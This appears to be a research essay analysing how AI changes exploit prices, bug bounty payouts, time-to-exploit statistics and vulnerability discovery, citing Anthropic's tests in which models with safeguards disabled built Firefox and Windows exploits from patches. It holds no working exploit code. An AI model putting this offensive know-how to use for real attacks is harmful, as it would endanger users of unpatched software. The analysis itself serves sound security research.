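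Exploits can also become cheap because they leak. ForkLog describes Coruna, a toolkit of 23 iPhone exploits that a US defence contractor probably wrote. It later reached thieves in China, who used it against cryptocurrency owners. Another iPhone toolkit, DarkSword, appeared free on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026. So a criminal who acquires a government-grade exploit hasn't necessarily used AI to get it.

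### The value of a long life

An exploit loses much of its value once someone else finds the flaw and the software's maker fixes it. The best estimate of how long that took before AI comes from RAND's study, in which Ablon and Bogart found that zero-day exploits and their vulnerabilities lasted 6.9 years on average. The slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* give about a 5.7% chance that someone else would find a given flaw in any one year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance over five years would be about 25%. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, the five-year chance would be 97%.

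Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that a quarter of the vulnerabilities lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The data covered 2002 to 2016 and came from one anonymous research group, some of whose members had worked for governments, so they may not represent the whole market. Ellis thinks the 6.9-year average almost certainly overstates how long an exploit would last in 2026. That seems likely, but it is Ellis's judgement rather than a new measurement.

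Suppose an exploit is worth $1 million to an intelligence service for each year it works. If it works for 6.9 years, it is worth $6.9 million, without discounting the later years. If AI helps other people find the flaw and the exploit lasts only one year, it is worth $1 million, about 86% less. The exploit still costs just as much to produce, and no new attack has become possible, but someone who saw only the price might wrongly conclude that AI had made the work 86% cheaper.

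Discounting makes a small difference. If the buyer values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, the fall is about 81%. The buyer's purpose matters more. In 2016 the FBI paid Azimuth, one of the firms that later became Trenchant, $900,000 for a way into a single iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting. For a job like that, an exploit that works for a week may be as good as one that works for seven years.

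Many contracts already account for how long an exploit keeps working. Hacking Team paid for one of its Flash exploits in three monthly installments of 50%, 25% and 25%. Operation Zero's contracts with Williams generally promised further payments if the code kept working, and one included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. If buyers expect exploits to stop working sooner, they can pay less upfront and leave the total unchanged, so a published maximum price wouldn't show the change.

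### The half-day dispute

In August 2026 Claudia d'Antoine, chief executive of the offensive-security firm Margin Research, proposed the name "half-days" for exploits in software that people search heavily with AI. The flaw is technically still a zero-day, because the software's maker doesn't know about it. But many people are pointing the same powerful models at the same code, so the seller should assume that someone else will soon find it. D'Antoine describes such a flaw as already "halfway to n", meaning halfway to being an N-day.

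d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, expects the effect to be strongest in the most popular software. Many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, she argues, and popular products are the natural targets to train models on. A half-day is as valuable as any other zero-day, but only briefly. Buyers therefore have to use it quickly, and sellers have to automate. She thinks the lone hacker who perfects one exploit for a huge payment probably no longer has a viable business.

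Sellers who use another company's AI model also risk revealing the flaw to that company. The exploit could then lose its exclusivity even if no rival finds the flaw independently.

Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that the most valuable exploits are becoming more valuable. He agrees that a flaw anyone can find with a simple prompt is worth almost nothing, because everyone using that model can find it too. But every common tool still misses some flaws, and Vlcek says these are worth the most. His main evidence is that the top offer rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7–9 million now. He argues that if discovery were becoming a commodity, the extra supply would have pushed prices down.

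The dates undermine this argument, because the $7–9 million offers come from Crowdfense's 2024 list, so most of the rise happened before AI was good at finding serious flaws in popular software. Improved phone security or richer buyers could explain the rise. The offers are also maximums, although Vlcek writes as if brokers were paying them. Prices for the hardest targets can also be high while prices for everything else fall, as he partly accepts.

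His better evidence is that, in AISLE's own comparisons, different tools examining the same code found sets of flaws that barely overlapped. If that is true in general, one team's discovery doesn't make another team's exploit much less exclusive, and the half-day argument is weaker than it looks. But the essay doesn't show how much code AISLE compared or how serious the flaws were. Discoveries may overlap more for flaws valuable enough to sell, because more people look for them.

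d'Antoine's evidence is also thin. She points to a sharp rise in reported CVEs, while admitting that it doesn't correspond exactly to useful exploits, and she gives no prices. Her case rests mainly on the reasonable assumption that many searches of the same code will find some of the same flaws. A measurement of rediscovery since AI joined the search, comparable to RAND's 5.7%, would do more to settle the dispute than another list of offers.

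Both firms have a commercial interest in what they argue about the market, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Margin Research benefits if governments decide that they need faster production and closer work with companies like it. AISLE benefits if defenders decide that ordinary AI models aren't enough, and Vlcek's essay ends by advertising AISLE's product.

Tracking the gap between broker offers and contest prizes could help test these views. TrendAI finds that Crowdfense offers about 20 to 40 times as much for a phone exploit chain as researchers could win at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organisers report the flaws to the makers. For home routers, the ratio is only two to five. Much of the gap pays for secrecy. It should shrink for software that AI searches heavily if d'Antoine is right, because secrecy won't last as long, and hold or grow for the hardest targets if Vlcek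 is right. The contest results are from 2023 and 2024, so for now they provide only a baseline for later comparison.

### What a change in price would show

The best price evidence that AI makes exploits cheaper to produce would be a series of contracts for similar exploits on similar terms. If AI has this effect, prices should fall for software that it searches well but not for products that it can't easily examine. Comparing the two groups would help separate AI's effect from changes in general demand, but not from a security improvement in one product.

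Even then, prices could fall by the same amount because exploits stop working sooner. To distinguish the two causes, we would need to know how long each exploit worked, which public price lists don't report. Buyers should pay less for each month of access if AI has made exploits cheaper to produce, but about the same per month, and less in total, if it has only shortened their lives. In the invented example, the exploit's total value falls by 86%, but a month of access is still worth about $83,000.

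Prices are even weaker evidence of how quickly exploits are developed. The six-hour deals in BI.ZONE's study show how fast an exploit sold, not how fast anyone found the flaw or built the exploit. A contract to deliver an exploit by a set date might show whether development had sped up, but d'Antoine says that customers generally don't specify what they want in advance.

If AI lowers the skill needed to develop exploits, new sellers could enter the market and push down prices for easier targets. But we can't infer a seller's skill from a price, and a surge in cheap adverts could come from swindlers as easily as from beginners using AI. To conclude that AI had enabled new sellers, we would need to know that the exploits worked and that the sellers couldn't have built them without it.

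AI might make new attacks possible without any visible effect on the exploit market. A government with its own powerful model could find exploits that no human team could have found, and it would have no reason to buy or sell them. If it stopped buying from brokers, demand would fall and prices might fall too, even though its abilities had reached a new high. A very high offer also doesn't prove that an attack is possible, since Operation Zero could advertise $20 million for a chain of phone exploits whether or not anyone could build one.

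## Reading bug bounty payouts

Software makers buy flaws too, and many have changed what they pay since AI became good at finding them. Some programmes have stopped paying for ordinary flaws, while the largest companies offer more than ever for the hardest exploits. Rewards depend partly on what the maker wants to buy, how much money it has and how many bad reports it must read, so these changes don't prove that AI has made easy flaws nearly free to find and left the hard ones to people.

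### How a maker sets a bounty

A bug bounty is a payment by a software maker or sponsor for a privately reported vulnerability. The maker pays for the chance to publish a fix, which would end the lasting secret access that an exploit broker's customers pay for. Makers often require only enough proof to reproduce the flaw, which takes less work than writing a dependable exploit, and they normally pay only the first person to report each flaw.

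A maker also has a budget. Many companies run their bounties through HackerOne, a platform that handles reports from outside researchers. According to its AWS listing, customers commit to a sum for rewards in advance and pay a fee if they exceed it. If a company receives twice as many valid reports as it expected, it has to find more money, pay less for each report or turn some away.

The maker has to check every report, including the invalid ones. If the reward is *R*, checking a report costs *c* and a share *v* of reports are valid, each real flaw costs the maker *R* + *c*/*v*. With a $1,000 reward and $100 of an engineer's time per report, a real flaw costs about $1,667 when 15% of reports are valid and $3,000 when 5% are, although the researcher receives $1,000 in both cases.

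### Ordinary flaws: paused and closed programmes

Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data transfer tool curl, gives the history of its bug bounty in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). From 2019 the programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each. More than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg blames "AI slop", meaning reports written with AI about flaws that don't exist, and worse work by people. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports. It also left HackerOne, but decided within a month that leaving had been a mistake and went back, according to *curl security moves again* (2026).

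The money for curl's rewards had come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into and HackerOne runs. The fund stopped accepting new submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne (2026) said this was because AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and more widely, which had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. The fund had paid 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project to support fixes. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, which many web applications run on, was one of the first projects to lose its rewards, though it still accepts reports.

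Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bug bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, had more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of poor quality. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July, as Hale reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

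On 1 October, Google's open-source bug bounty programme stopped taking reports until 2027, as Poireault reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Google said the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid. The programme's rewards ran from $100 to $31,337, so the pause affects large payments as well as small ones.

### The hardest exploits: larger rewards

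In spring 2026 Google raised its highest Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. To earn it, a researcher must take over the security chip in a Pixel phone without the owner doing anything, and keep that access. The reward for the same attack without lasting access rose from $500,000 to $750,000. Google said it was prioritizing the kinds of flaws that are harder for AI tools to detect.

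Google cut its ordinary Chrome rewards at the same time. The base payment for a memory-safety flaw, a common bug in which a program mishandles its memory, became $500, and researchers complained that some rewards were a tenth of what they had been. Google still offered up to $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain.

Google later reversed part of the cuts, according to Kovacs's *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (2026). On 13 October it quadrupled the base payment to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for more serious memory flaws, as Gangwar reported in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (2026). The new rates also apply to reports sent since 30 April that Google was still evaluating.

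Google doesn't seem to have been trying to save money overall. It paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, SecurityWeek reports. The 2025 total was up more than 40% and went to over 700 researchers, an average of roughly $24,000 each (Google, 2026). Google has since added a $250,000 reward for architectural flaws that give an attacker administrator control in its cloud (Arghire, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*, 2026). OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional findings (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

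Apple's $2 million maximum dates from November 2025. Bonuses can raise the total above $5 million, for example when an exploit also defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. Apple said it increased the maximum because its defences had made exploits harder to build and because it wanted to learn about the kind of exploit chain that spyware companies spend millions of dollars developing. Neither reason depends on what AI can do, and Apple announced the increase months before Mythos. It also began paying $1,000 for some low-impact reports, mostly to encourage newcomers, while other programmes were struggling with too many such reports.

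### Why have the two ends moved apart?

AI may have made ordinary flaws so cheap to find that makers no longer need to pay much for them. False reports may have made it too expensive to run an open programme. Or sponsors may have run short of money. Each cause would leave different traces in a programme's records:

| Main cause | Valid reports per month | Share of reports that are valid | Payment per valid report of equal severity |
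|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap discovery | Rise | Steady or rising | Falls, most for easy flaws |
| False reports | Little change | Falls | Little change until the programme closes |
| Shortage of money | Little change | Little change | Falls or stops where funding has dried up |

The best evidence that vulnerabilities have become easier to find comes from HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, she says reports rose 76% in a year while the share that were valid held steady. If so, valid reports also rose by about 76%. HackerOne sells help with handling reports, so it has a reason to present the increase as useful, but an increase in false reports alone would have lowered the valid share.

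Valid bug reports made with AI's help are a recent development. Stenberg had not seen one as of May 2025, according to Willison (2025). But HackerOne's totals for that year included more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'*.

Software makers can also now find more flaws without outsiders. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the company uses its Gemini models to find, sort and patch flaws in Chrome. Its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for Chrome 156, released in October, lists 353 security fixes, including six for critical flaws. Google reported one of the six itself, a researcher at Anthropic reported four, and OpenAI's Codex Security reported one. The update lists no reward for any of the six. A maker that receives critical findings free from AI companies has less reason to pay outside researchers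 for minor ones.

In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee, who runs operations at HackerOne, says programmes that cover open-source code are getting more duplicate reports because many researchers run AI scanners on the same code. This supports d'Antoine's half-day argument that other people will soon find what one person's AI has found. But Lee gives no duplication rate, so we can't tell how quickly that happens or whether it applies to flaws valuable enough for a broker to buy.

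False reports explain curl's decision better. The Internet Bug Bounty was paying the rewards, so money wasn't the problem. The confirmed share of reports fell by two-thirds, whereas a flood of real flaws would have raised it. But curl was unusual. Stenberg reports that over the same four quarters, the number of reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects with bounties, stayed about the same or fell slightly. False reports seem to have become a wider problem in 2026, when Nextcloud, Bugcrowd and Google all complained of them.

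AI may also make false reports cheaper to handle. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses each report for $2 and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. At that price, checking 1,390 reports would cost about $2,800, and a real flaw in the invented example above would cost $1,040 instead of $3,000, even with only 5% of reports valid. This estimate is too optimistic because the system would disagree with a human on about 200 of Elastic's reports, and a mistaken rejection could leave a serious flaw open. Apple avoids some of this judgement by hiding "Target Flags" in its operating systems. A researcher who captures one proves how much control the exploit gives.

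The Internet Bug Bounty's pause is harder to attribute to false reports, because the fund paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, fixed and made public. A made-up report took up volunteers' time but cost the fund almost nothing. HackerOne's explanation, that flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed, fits these rules, and a shortage of money might too. Node.js announced its own pause under the headline *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, but the funding it lost came from the Internet Bug Bounty, so the headline doesn't explain why the fund itself stopped paying.

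A cut in rewards would be just as hard to interpret. A fund might halve its payment per finding because it received twice as many valid findings, or because its sponsors gave half as much.

To separate the causes, a programme would need to publish its monthly reports, valid reports, duplicates and payments, broken down by severity and product. Figures for the hours staff spent checking reports and the money remaining would also help. Averages across products could mislead, because the average payment would change if researchers moved from one kind of target to another, even if every price stayed the same. At Google's invitation-only hacking events in 2025, researchers earned about $12,300 per report on cloud products but about $4,900 at an event in Las Vegas.

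### What the payouts imply about cost and skill

The increase in valid reports is good evidence that AI has made ordinary flaws cheaper to find. The size of the rewards is much weaker evidence. Google probably raised its base payment for Chrome flaws from $500 to $2,000 because $500 didn't attract the reports it wanted. If the payment had tracked the cost of finding a flaw, that cost would have quadrupled in about six months, yet Xint's cost estimates for critical Chrome flaws fell sharply over the summer.

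The flood of bad reports shows that AI has lowered the skill needed to write a convincing report, but it doesn't show the same for finding a real flaw. Computing describes reports from novices who barely understand them, experienced researchers misled by AI agents, and AI developers who have automated the whole process. A valid report from an automated system may depend heavily on the skill of the expert who built the system.

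Better evidence of a skill-floor effect would be a rise in valid, serious findings from people who had no success before they used AI. New entry rules could hide such a rise. Node.js, for example, has introduced a requirement based on Signal, HackerOne's measure of a reporter's past record. If beginners can't submit reports, we can't judge their ability from their absence in the results.

### Can AI earn the top rewards?

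In August 2026, XBOW built the AI-assisted Chrome chain mentioned earlier, and Google paid it the first $250,000 full-chain reward under the new rules. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimates in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build the chain. XBOW's first submission took two months and the winning one took six days. According to The Hacker News, XBOW used a model that OpenAI offers to the public.

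At the $500,000 salary from the Google study, the old method would have cost $1 million to $1.5 million in labour, several times the reward. Even if four people had worked on XBOW's chain for all six days, their time would have cost less than $50,000, plus computing. The estimate for the old method comes from a company that sells AI hacking tools, and XBOW's experts still planned the work. But if that estimate is even roughly right, AI turned a prize that wasn't worth pursuing for the money into a very profitable one. People could already build such chains, so AI made them cheaper and faster to build rather than newly possible.

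A software maker may offer a high reward because an attack would do great harm, or because better defences have made the attack take more work. Google gave the second reason in its spring announcement, saying it had been changing its products to make full exploit chains harder to achieve, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Neither reason rules out a role for AI. Companies may also never pay the maximum they advertise. Google's largest single payout was $605,000, in 2022, according to Computing.

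An unclaimed reward might be more informative. Apple offered $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud, which nobody had demonstrated when it announced its new rewards. If that reward stayed unclaimed while skilled teams spent heavily trying to win it with the strongest models, we would have some evidence that AI could not yet carry out the attack, though people might not be able to either.

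## Reading time-to-exploit data

The usual measure of how fast attackers work is time to exploit, the time from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. Published averages have fallen steeply, but most of the fall happened too early for AI to have caused it, although people often take it as a sign that AI has made attackers faster. A June 2026 experiment in which Anthropic timed its own models on real patches is much better evidence of AI's effect on speed.

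### The published figures

The best-known time-to-exploit series comes from Google's Mandiant. It covers only flaws that attackers have used, and it measures time from the day the patch came out.

| Period | Mean time to exploit | Share that were zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days | – |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 61% |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – |
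| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – |

The figures up to 2022 come from Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*, those for 2023 from CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, and the last two from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher takes the −7 figure to mean that attackers now routinely exploit vulnerabilities before a patch exists. But Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

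Rapid7, another security company, measures the time from when a flaw's CVE record appears to when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV. According to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), the median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days. These figures cover only flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10.

A third company, VulnCheck, keeps a much longer list of exploited flaws than CISA does, and added 884 flaws in 2025 to CISA's 245. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had used 29% of the 884 on or before the day the CVE record appeared, up from 24% in 2024. The share fell back to 23% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack also fell, from 120 days to 80.

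| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| None, or attack came first | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1–2 years | 10% | 11% |
| Over 2 years | 26% | 19% |

If AI were helping attackers turn fresh disclosures into exploits, we would expect them to exploit more flaws 1 to 31 days after publication. VulnCheck counted 75 such flaws in six months, compared with 80 in the whole of 2025, so the rate nearly doubled just as much more capable agents appeared. This is the most suggestive result in the three series, but it's still weak evidence. A third of the flaws added in early 2026 were in content management systems such as WordPress, a larger share than before, and the most frequent first reporter was Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress. A change in who reports attacks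 could have produced the increase. If we include flaws exploited before publication, the total by day 31 was about 200 per half-year, much as in 2024 and 2025.

These shares can change a lot with the mix of products. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026) counts attacks up to 28 October. Attackers were already using 25% of the exploited flaws in Chinese products when the flaws were published, compared with 57% for another group of products.

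Companies also use "time to exploit" for very different data. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that the security firm Flashpoint put the average at 44 days for 2025. Mandiant's figure for the same year is −7 days. More than 80% of the exploited flaws in Flashpoint's data were N-days, compared with only 30% in Mandiant's 2023 data.

### How one zero-day makes the average negative

Suppose attackers used five flaws last year, one of them 100 days before its patch came out and the other four 3, 8, 15 and 24 days after. The median is 8 days. The mean is −10 days, which could give the impression that attackers usually beat the patch, even though four of the five attacks came after it.

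Suppose the only change next year is that the zero-day attack starts 150 days before the patch. The mean falls to −20 days and the median stays at 8, although nobody has become faster at exploiting patched flaws.

Real zero-day attacks can start even earlier than that. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes an older study by Bilge and Dumitras, who used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those attacks had gone on for 312 days on average. A mean can also mislead in the other direction. For 3,164 flaws with public exploit code, the same paper reports a median of 2 days until the code appeared, but a mean of 91.

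When their mean time-to-exploit fell from 44 days to 32, Mandiant's researchers wrote that N-day timelines "may have grown slightly" and that zero-days had skewed the average, Duo reports. The mean also depended on how they treated the seven flaws, out of 246, that had no patch. They stopped counting days for those flaws at the end of the year. Without that rule, the mean would have been 20 days.

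A negative figure also depends on how quickly the software's maker responds. If attackers start using a flaw on 1 March and the maker releases a patch on 8 March, the time to exploit is −7 days. If the maker releases the patch on 7 April instead, it is −37 days, even though the attackers did the same thing. A more negative mean could therefore come from slower patching, or from investigators becoming better at finding when attacks began.

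A trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values, doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. It can be negative even when attackers started using most of the flaws after disclosure, contrary to what the security company StackHawk (2026) argues. Suppose attackers started using 20 of 100 flaws 150 days before disclosure and the other 80 ten days after it. If we drop the ten lowest values and the ten highest, the mean of the rest is −10 days.

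### Other reasons the numbers fall

Attackers got faster at exploiting patched flaws, but much of that change happened before AI agents were good at hacking. In Mandiant's data for 2021 and 2022, attackers first exploited 29 of 93 N-days (31%) within a month. In 2023 the share was 56%, and attackers exploited 12% of N-days within a day, according to CPO Magazine. The overall mean time-to-exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–2019 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop came by 2023. Gemini 2.0 Flash still failed most of Google DeepMind's hacking challenges in 2025, and Anthropic announced Mythos after Mandiant's series ended.

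Rapid7's figures have a different weakness, because they depend on when CISA adds a flaw to the KEV, which may be long after the first attack. The fall from 8.5 days to 5.0 could therefore mean that attackers sped up or that CISA did. Garrity found that VulnCheck had evidence of exploitation earlier than CISA in most cases, sometimes by years. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against vulnerable machines it had set up to watch for attacks. CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws by the time of the report.

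VulnCheck uses the CVE publication date as a stand-in for the day defenders learn about a flaw, which can also mislead because some flaws become public before they have a CVE number. VulnCheck itself published the CVE records for 81 of the 884 flaws. If it sees attackers using an old flaw without a CVE number and then publishes a record, the flaw counts as exploited on or before its publication date, no matter how long people have known about it.

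Recent years also look faster than they will in the end, because some attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's cybersecurity rules for products, reports that the median time to exploit was close to 550 days for flaws from 2019 to 2021 at every level of severity, but 3 to 11 days for those from 2024 to 2026. There have been at least four years for late attacks on the older flaws to occur, while a flaw from 2026 hasn't existed long enough to be first exploited after 550 days.

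When the data include negative values, this bias can pull the mean below zero. StackHawk accepts that the bias exists but says it "can only pull a number toward zero". Suppose that in the five-flaw example the last attack comes after 400 days instead of 24. The final mean will be about 65 days, but until that attack happens we have only the other four values, whose mean is −18.5. The simplest remedy is to follow every flaw for the same length of time after publication, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* does.

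The early figures in some series are too high for another reason. The Zero Day Clock, a popular dashboard, put the median time to exploit at 771 days in 2018 and 84 days in 2021, according to Resilient Cyber. Jericho (2026) objects in *Zero Day Clock* that almost nobody was keeping lists of exploited flaws in 2018. If attackers used a flaw that year but the first surviving record of an attack dates from 2021, the flaw appears to have gone three years without an attack.

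All these measures also leave out flaws that nobody has exploited, which can hide an effect of AI. Suppose attackers have always exploited easy flaws after five days and ignored difficult ones. If AI now lets them exploit the difficult ones too, after 30 days, the average time to exploit goes up even though AI has made attackers more dangerous.

Rapid7 does look at unexploited flaws, but its interpretation is doubtful. It counted flaws that EPSS, a widely used scoring system, rated at least 70% likely to be exploited but that nobody had yet seen attackers use. Their number fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025, which Rapid7 attributes to attackers using such flaws almost immediately. But exploited flaws in its data rose by only 75, from 71 to 146. Even if all 75 came from the high-risk group, they would explain little more than a quarter of the fall. EPSS scores fell generally that year, which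 probably explains most of the rest.

### Anthropic's test on real patches

A controlled test avoids most of these problems because the researchers know when the work began and who did it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models recent security patches and measured how long they took to build exploits for the flaws. A patch reveals what the software's maker changed, so a skilled person can use it to find the flaw, though this has usually been slow, specialised work.

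The researchers started with 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the code in web pages. They gave each of six models the source code change and copies of the software from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and couldn't see the original bug report. Anthropic turned off the safeguards that normally stop its public models from doing such work.

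The models first had to make the unpatched software crash, which showed that they had found the flaw and could trigger it. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, did this for 14 of the 18 patches. Opus 4.8 managed 11, and the older Opus 4.5 managed 2. Mythos Preview was also much more dependable. When the researchers gave three of the models 50 attempts at each patch, it succeeded every time on seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one.

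Turning a crash into an exploit takes further work, and the models differed more at this step. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the others built none.

The second test used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code. All the patches dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the patched flaws within six hours for about $2,200, while Opus 4.8 triggered 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each. Only Mythos Preview built exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It built eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

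Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of these 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft bases these ratings on what human researchers can do. A defender who uses them to decide which patches to postpone may now install some too late.

These times are the fastest of three attempts, and they assume that work on all the patches runs in parallel. Mythos Preview needed about 12 minutes for its first Firefox crash but had 13 crashes within 40 minutes, which would be impossible if it worked on the patches one after another. An attacker could also run many copies of a model in parallel, so the assumption is fair, but 12 hours isn't the total amount of work. The Windows times also exclude about two hours of automated file preparation.

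The targets were easier than real ones. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, so each exploit was at most one step in an attack on the full browser. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also left out finding targets, getting the exploit to them and avoiding detection, all of which take time and money in a real attack.

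They nevertheless conclude that one person with no special expertise can turn a month of patches into exploits "in a single afternoon" for a few thousand dollars. That goes further than their results. The Firefox exploits took 12 hours, the Windows exploits cost $15,700, specialists built the system the models worked in, and no novices took part.

The study also didn't time human experts on the same patches. Instead, Xiao and colleagues cite past attacks, including WannaCry, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. But WannaCry used a leaked exploit, so those 59 days don't measure how long it takes to write one. RAND's median of 22 days to build an exploit, or about $30,000 of work at the salary used earlier, is a better comparison, though it comes from different flaws and an earlier period. The gaps between 22 days and a few hours, and between $30,000 and $2,000, are so large that the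 speed and cost effects are very likely real even if the comparison is off by a lot.

### When the attack arrives before the fix

Faster exploit building matters most when it lets an attacker get in before the victim can install a patch. An attacker who needs *e* days to build the exploit and *r* days for the rest of the attack gets in if *e* + *r* is less than the patch gap of *g* days. AI makes a new break-in possible only if the gap is long enough for an attacker with AI but too short for one without it.

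Published patching times suggest that many gaps fall in this range. For the Firefox patches in Anthropic's study, the updated browser came out a median of 19 days after the fix appeared in the public source code. People using the normal release could not install the fix until then. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. Verizon's median time to fully fix a flaw is 43 days.

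Suppose the rest of the attack takes five days. Half a day is enough for any of the eight Firefox exploits, and RAND's median gives 22 days for a human expert:

| Patch gap | With AI (5.5 days) | Without AI (27 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (CISA's deadline for the most urgent flaws) | Too late | Too late |
| 11 days (Windows Autopatch restart) | Gets in | Too late |
| 19 days (Firefox median) | Gets in | Too late |
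| 43 days (Verizon median) | Gets in | Gets in |

At 11 and 19 days, the attack succeeds only with AI, so the added speed acts like a new capability. At 43 days, the attack would succeed without AI too, but AI gives the attacker about three more weeks to use the flaw. At three days, the attack would fail even if a model built the exploit instantly, because the other steps take five days.

Faster exploitation therefore does the most harm to those who patch fairly quickly. Xiao and colleagues expect medical devices and industrial control systems, which are slow or difficult to patch, to become even more exposed. Cheaper exploits may make that true, but faster ones add little when a system stays open for months. An older analysis in Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* found that companies took 159 days to fix half of their vulnerabilities, which is plenty of time for a human attacker.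 Qualys examined more than a billion patching records from 10,000 organisations and found that a larger share of critical flaws than before was still open after seven days and after 30 days.

AI has a ceiling effect here only if even the best human teams would be too slow. In 2023, people were already attacking some flaws within a day of the patch, so AI can't save much time on easy flaws, but it could save more on hard ones. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin that attackers used soon after an exploit became public, and a difficult one in Fortinet's VPN software that took them much longer to exploit, even though it drew immediate attention. Some of the eight Firefox exploits might have been too hard for any human team to build within 19 days, but a top team might also have built all eight in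 that time.

Software makers can change the answer by shortening the gap. Mozilla has moved Firefox's smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. In the example above, the attacker with AI would still get in during a seven-day gap, with a day and a half to spare, so Mozilla would need to release fixes within five days to keep them out.

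## Judging tests in which AI finds vulnerabilities

Each patch in Anthropic's N-day experiment pointed the models towards a flaw that somebody had already found. Finding a flaw that nobody has reported is more open-ended. AI now finds many such flaws, even in heavily tested software. It's harder to tell how much better each new model is at this, because spending on AI searches rose as the models improved.

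### How an AI search works

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the version of Mythos it announced in April to search for software flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked an AI agent to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported a flaw or gave up.

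Many agents do this at once, each concentrating on a different file so that they don't all find the same flaw. They start with the files the model rates most likely to contain a flaw. Another agent then filters out reports of trivial problems, and human experts check the most serious ones before Anthropic tells the software's maker.

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues discuss are memory-safety flaws. They chose these partly because an automatic tool can confirm them, which filters out false reports. We shouldn't expect as few false reports for flaws that no tool can check, such as a mistake in who can see which files.

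### What a fair comparison holds fixed

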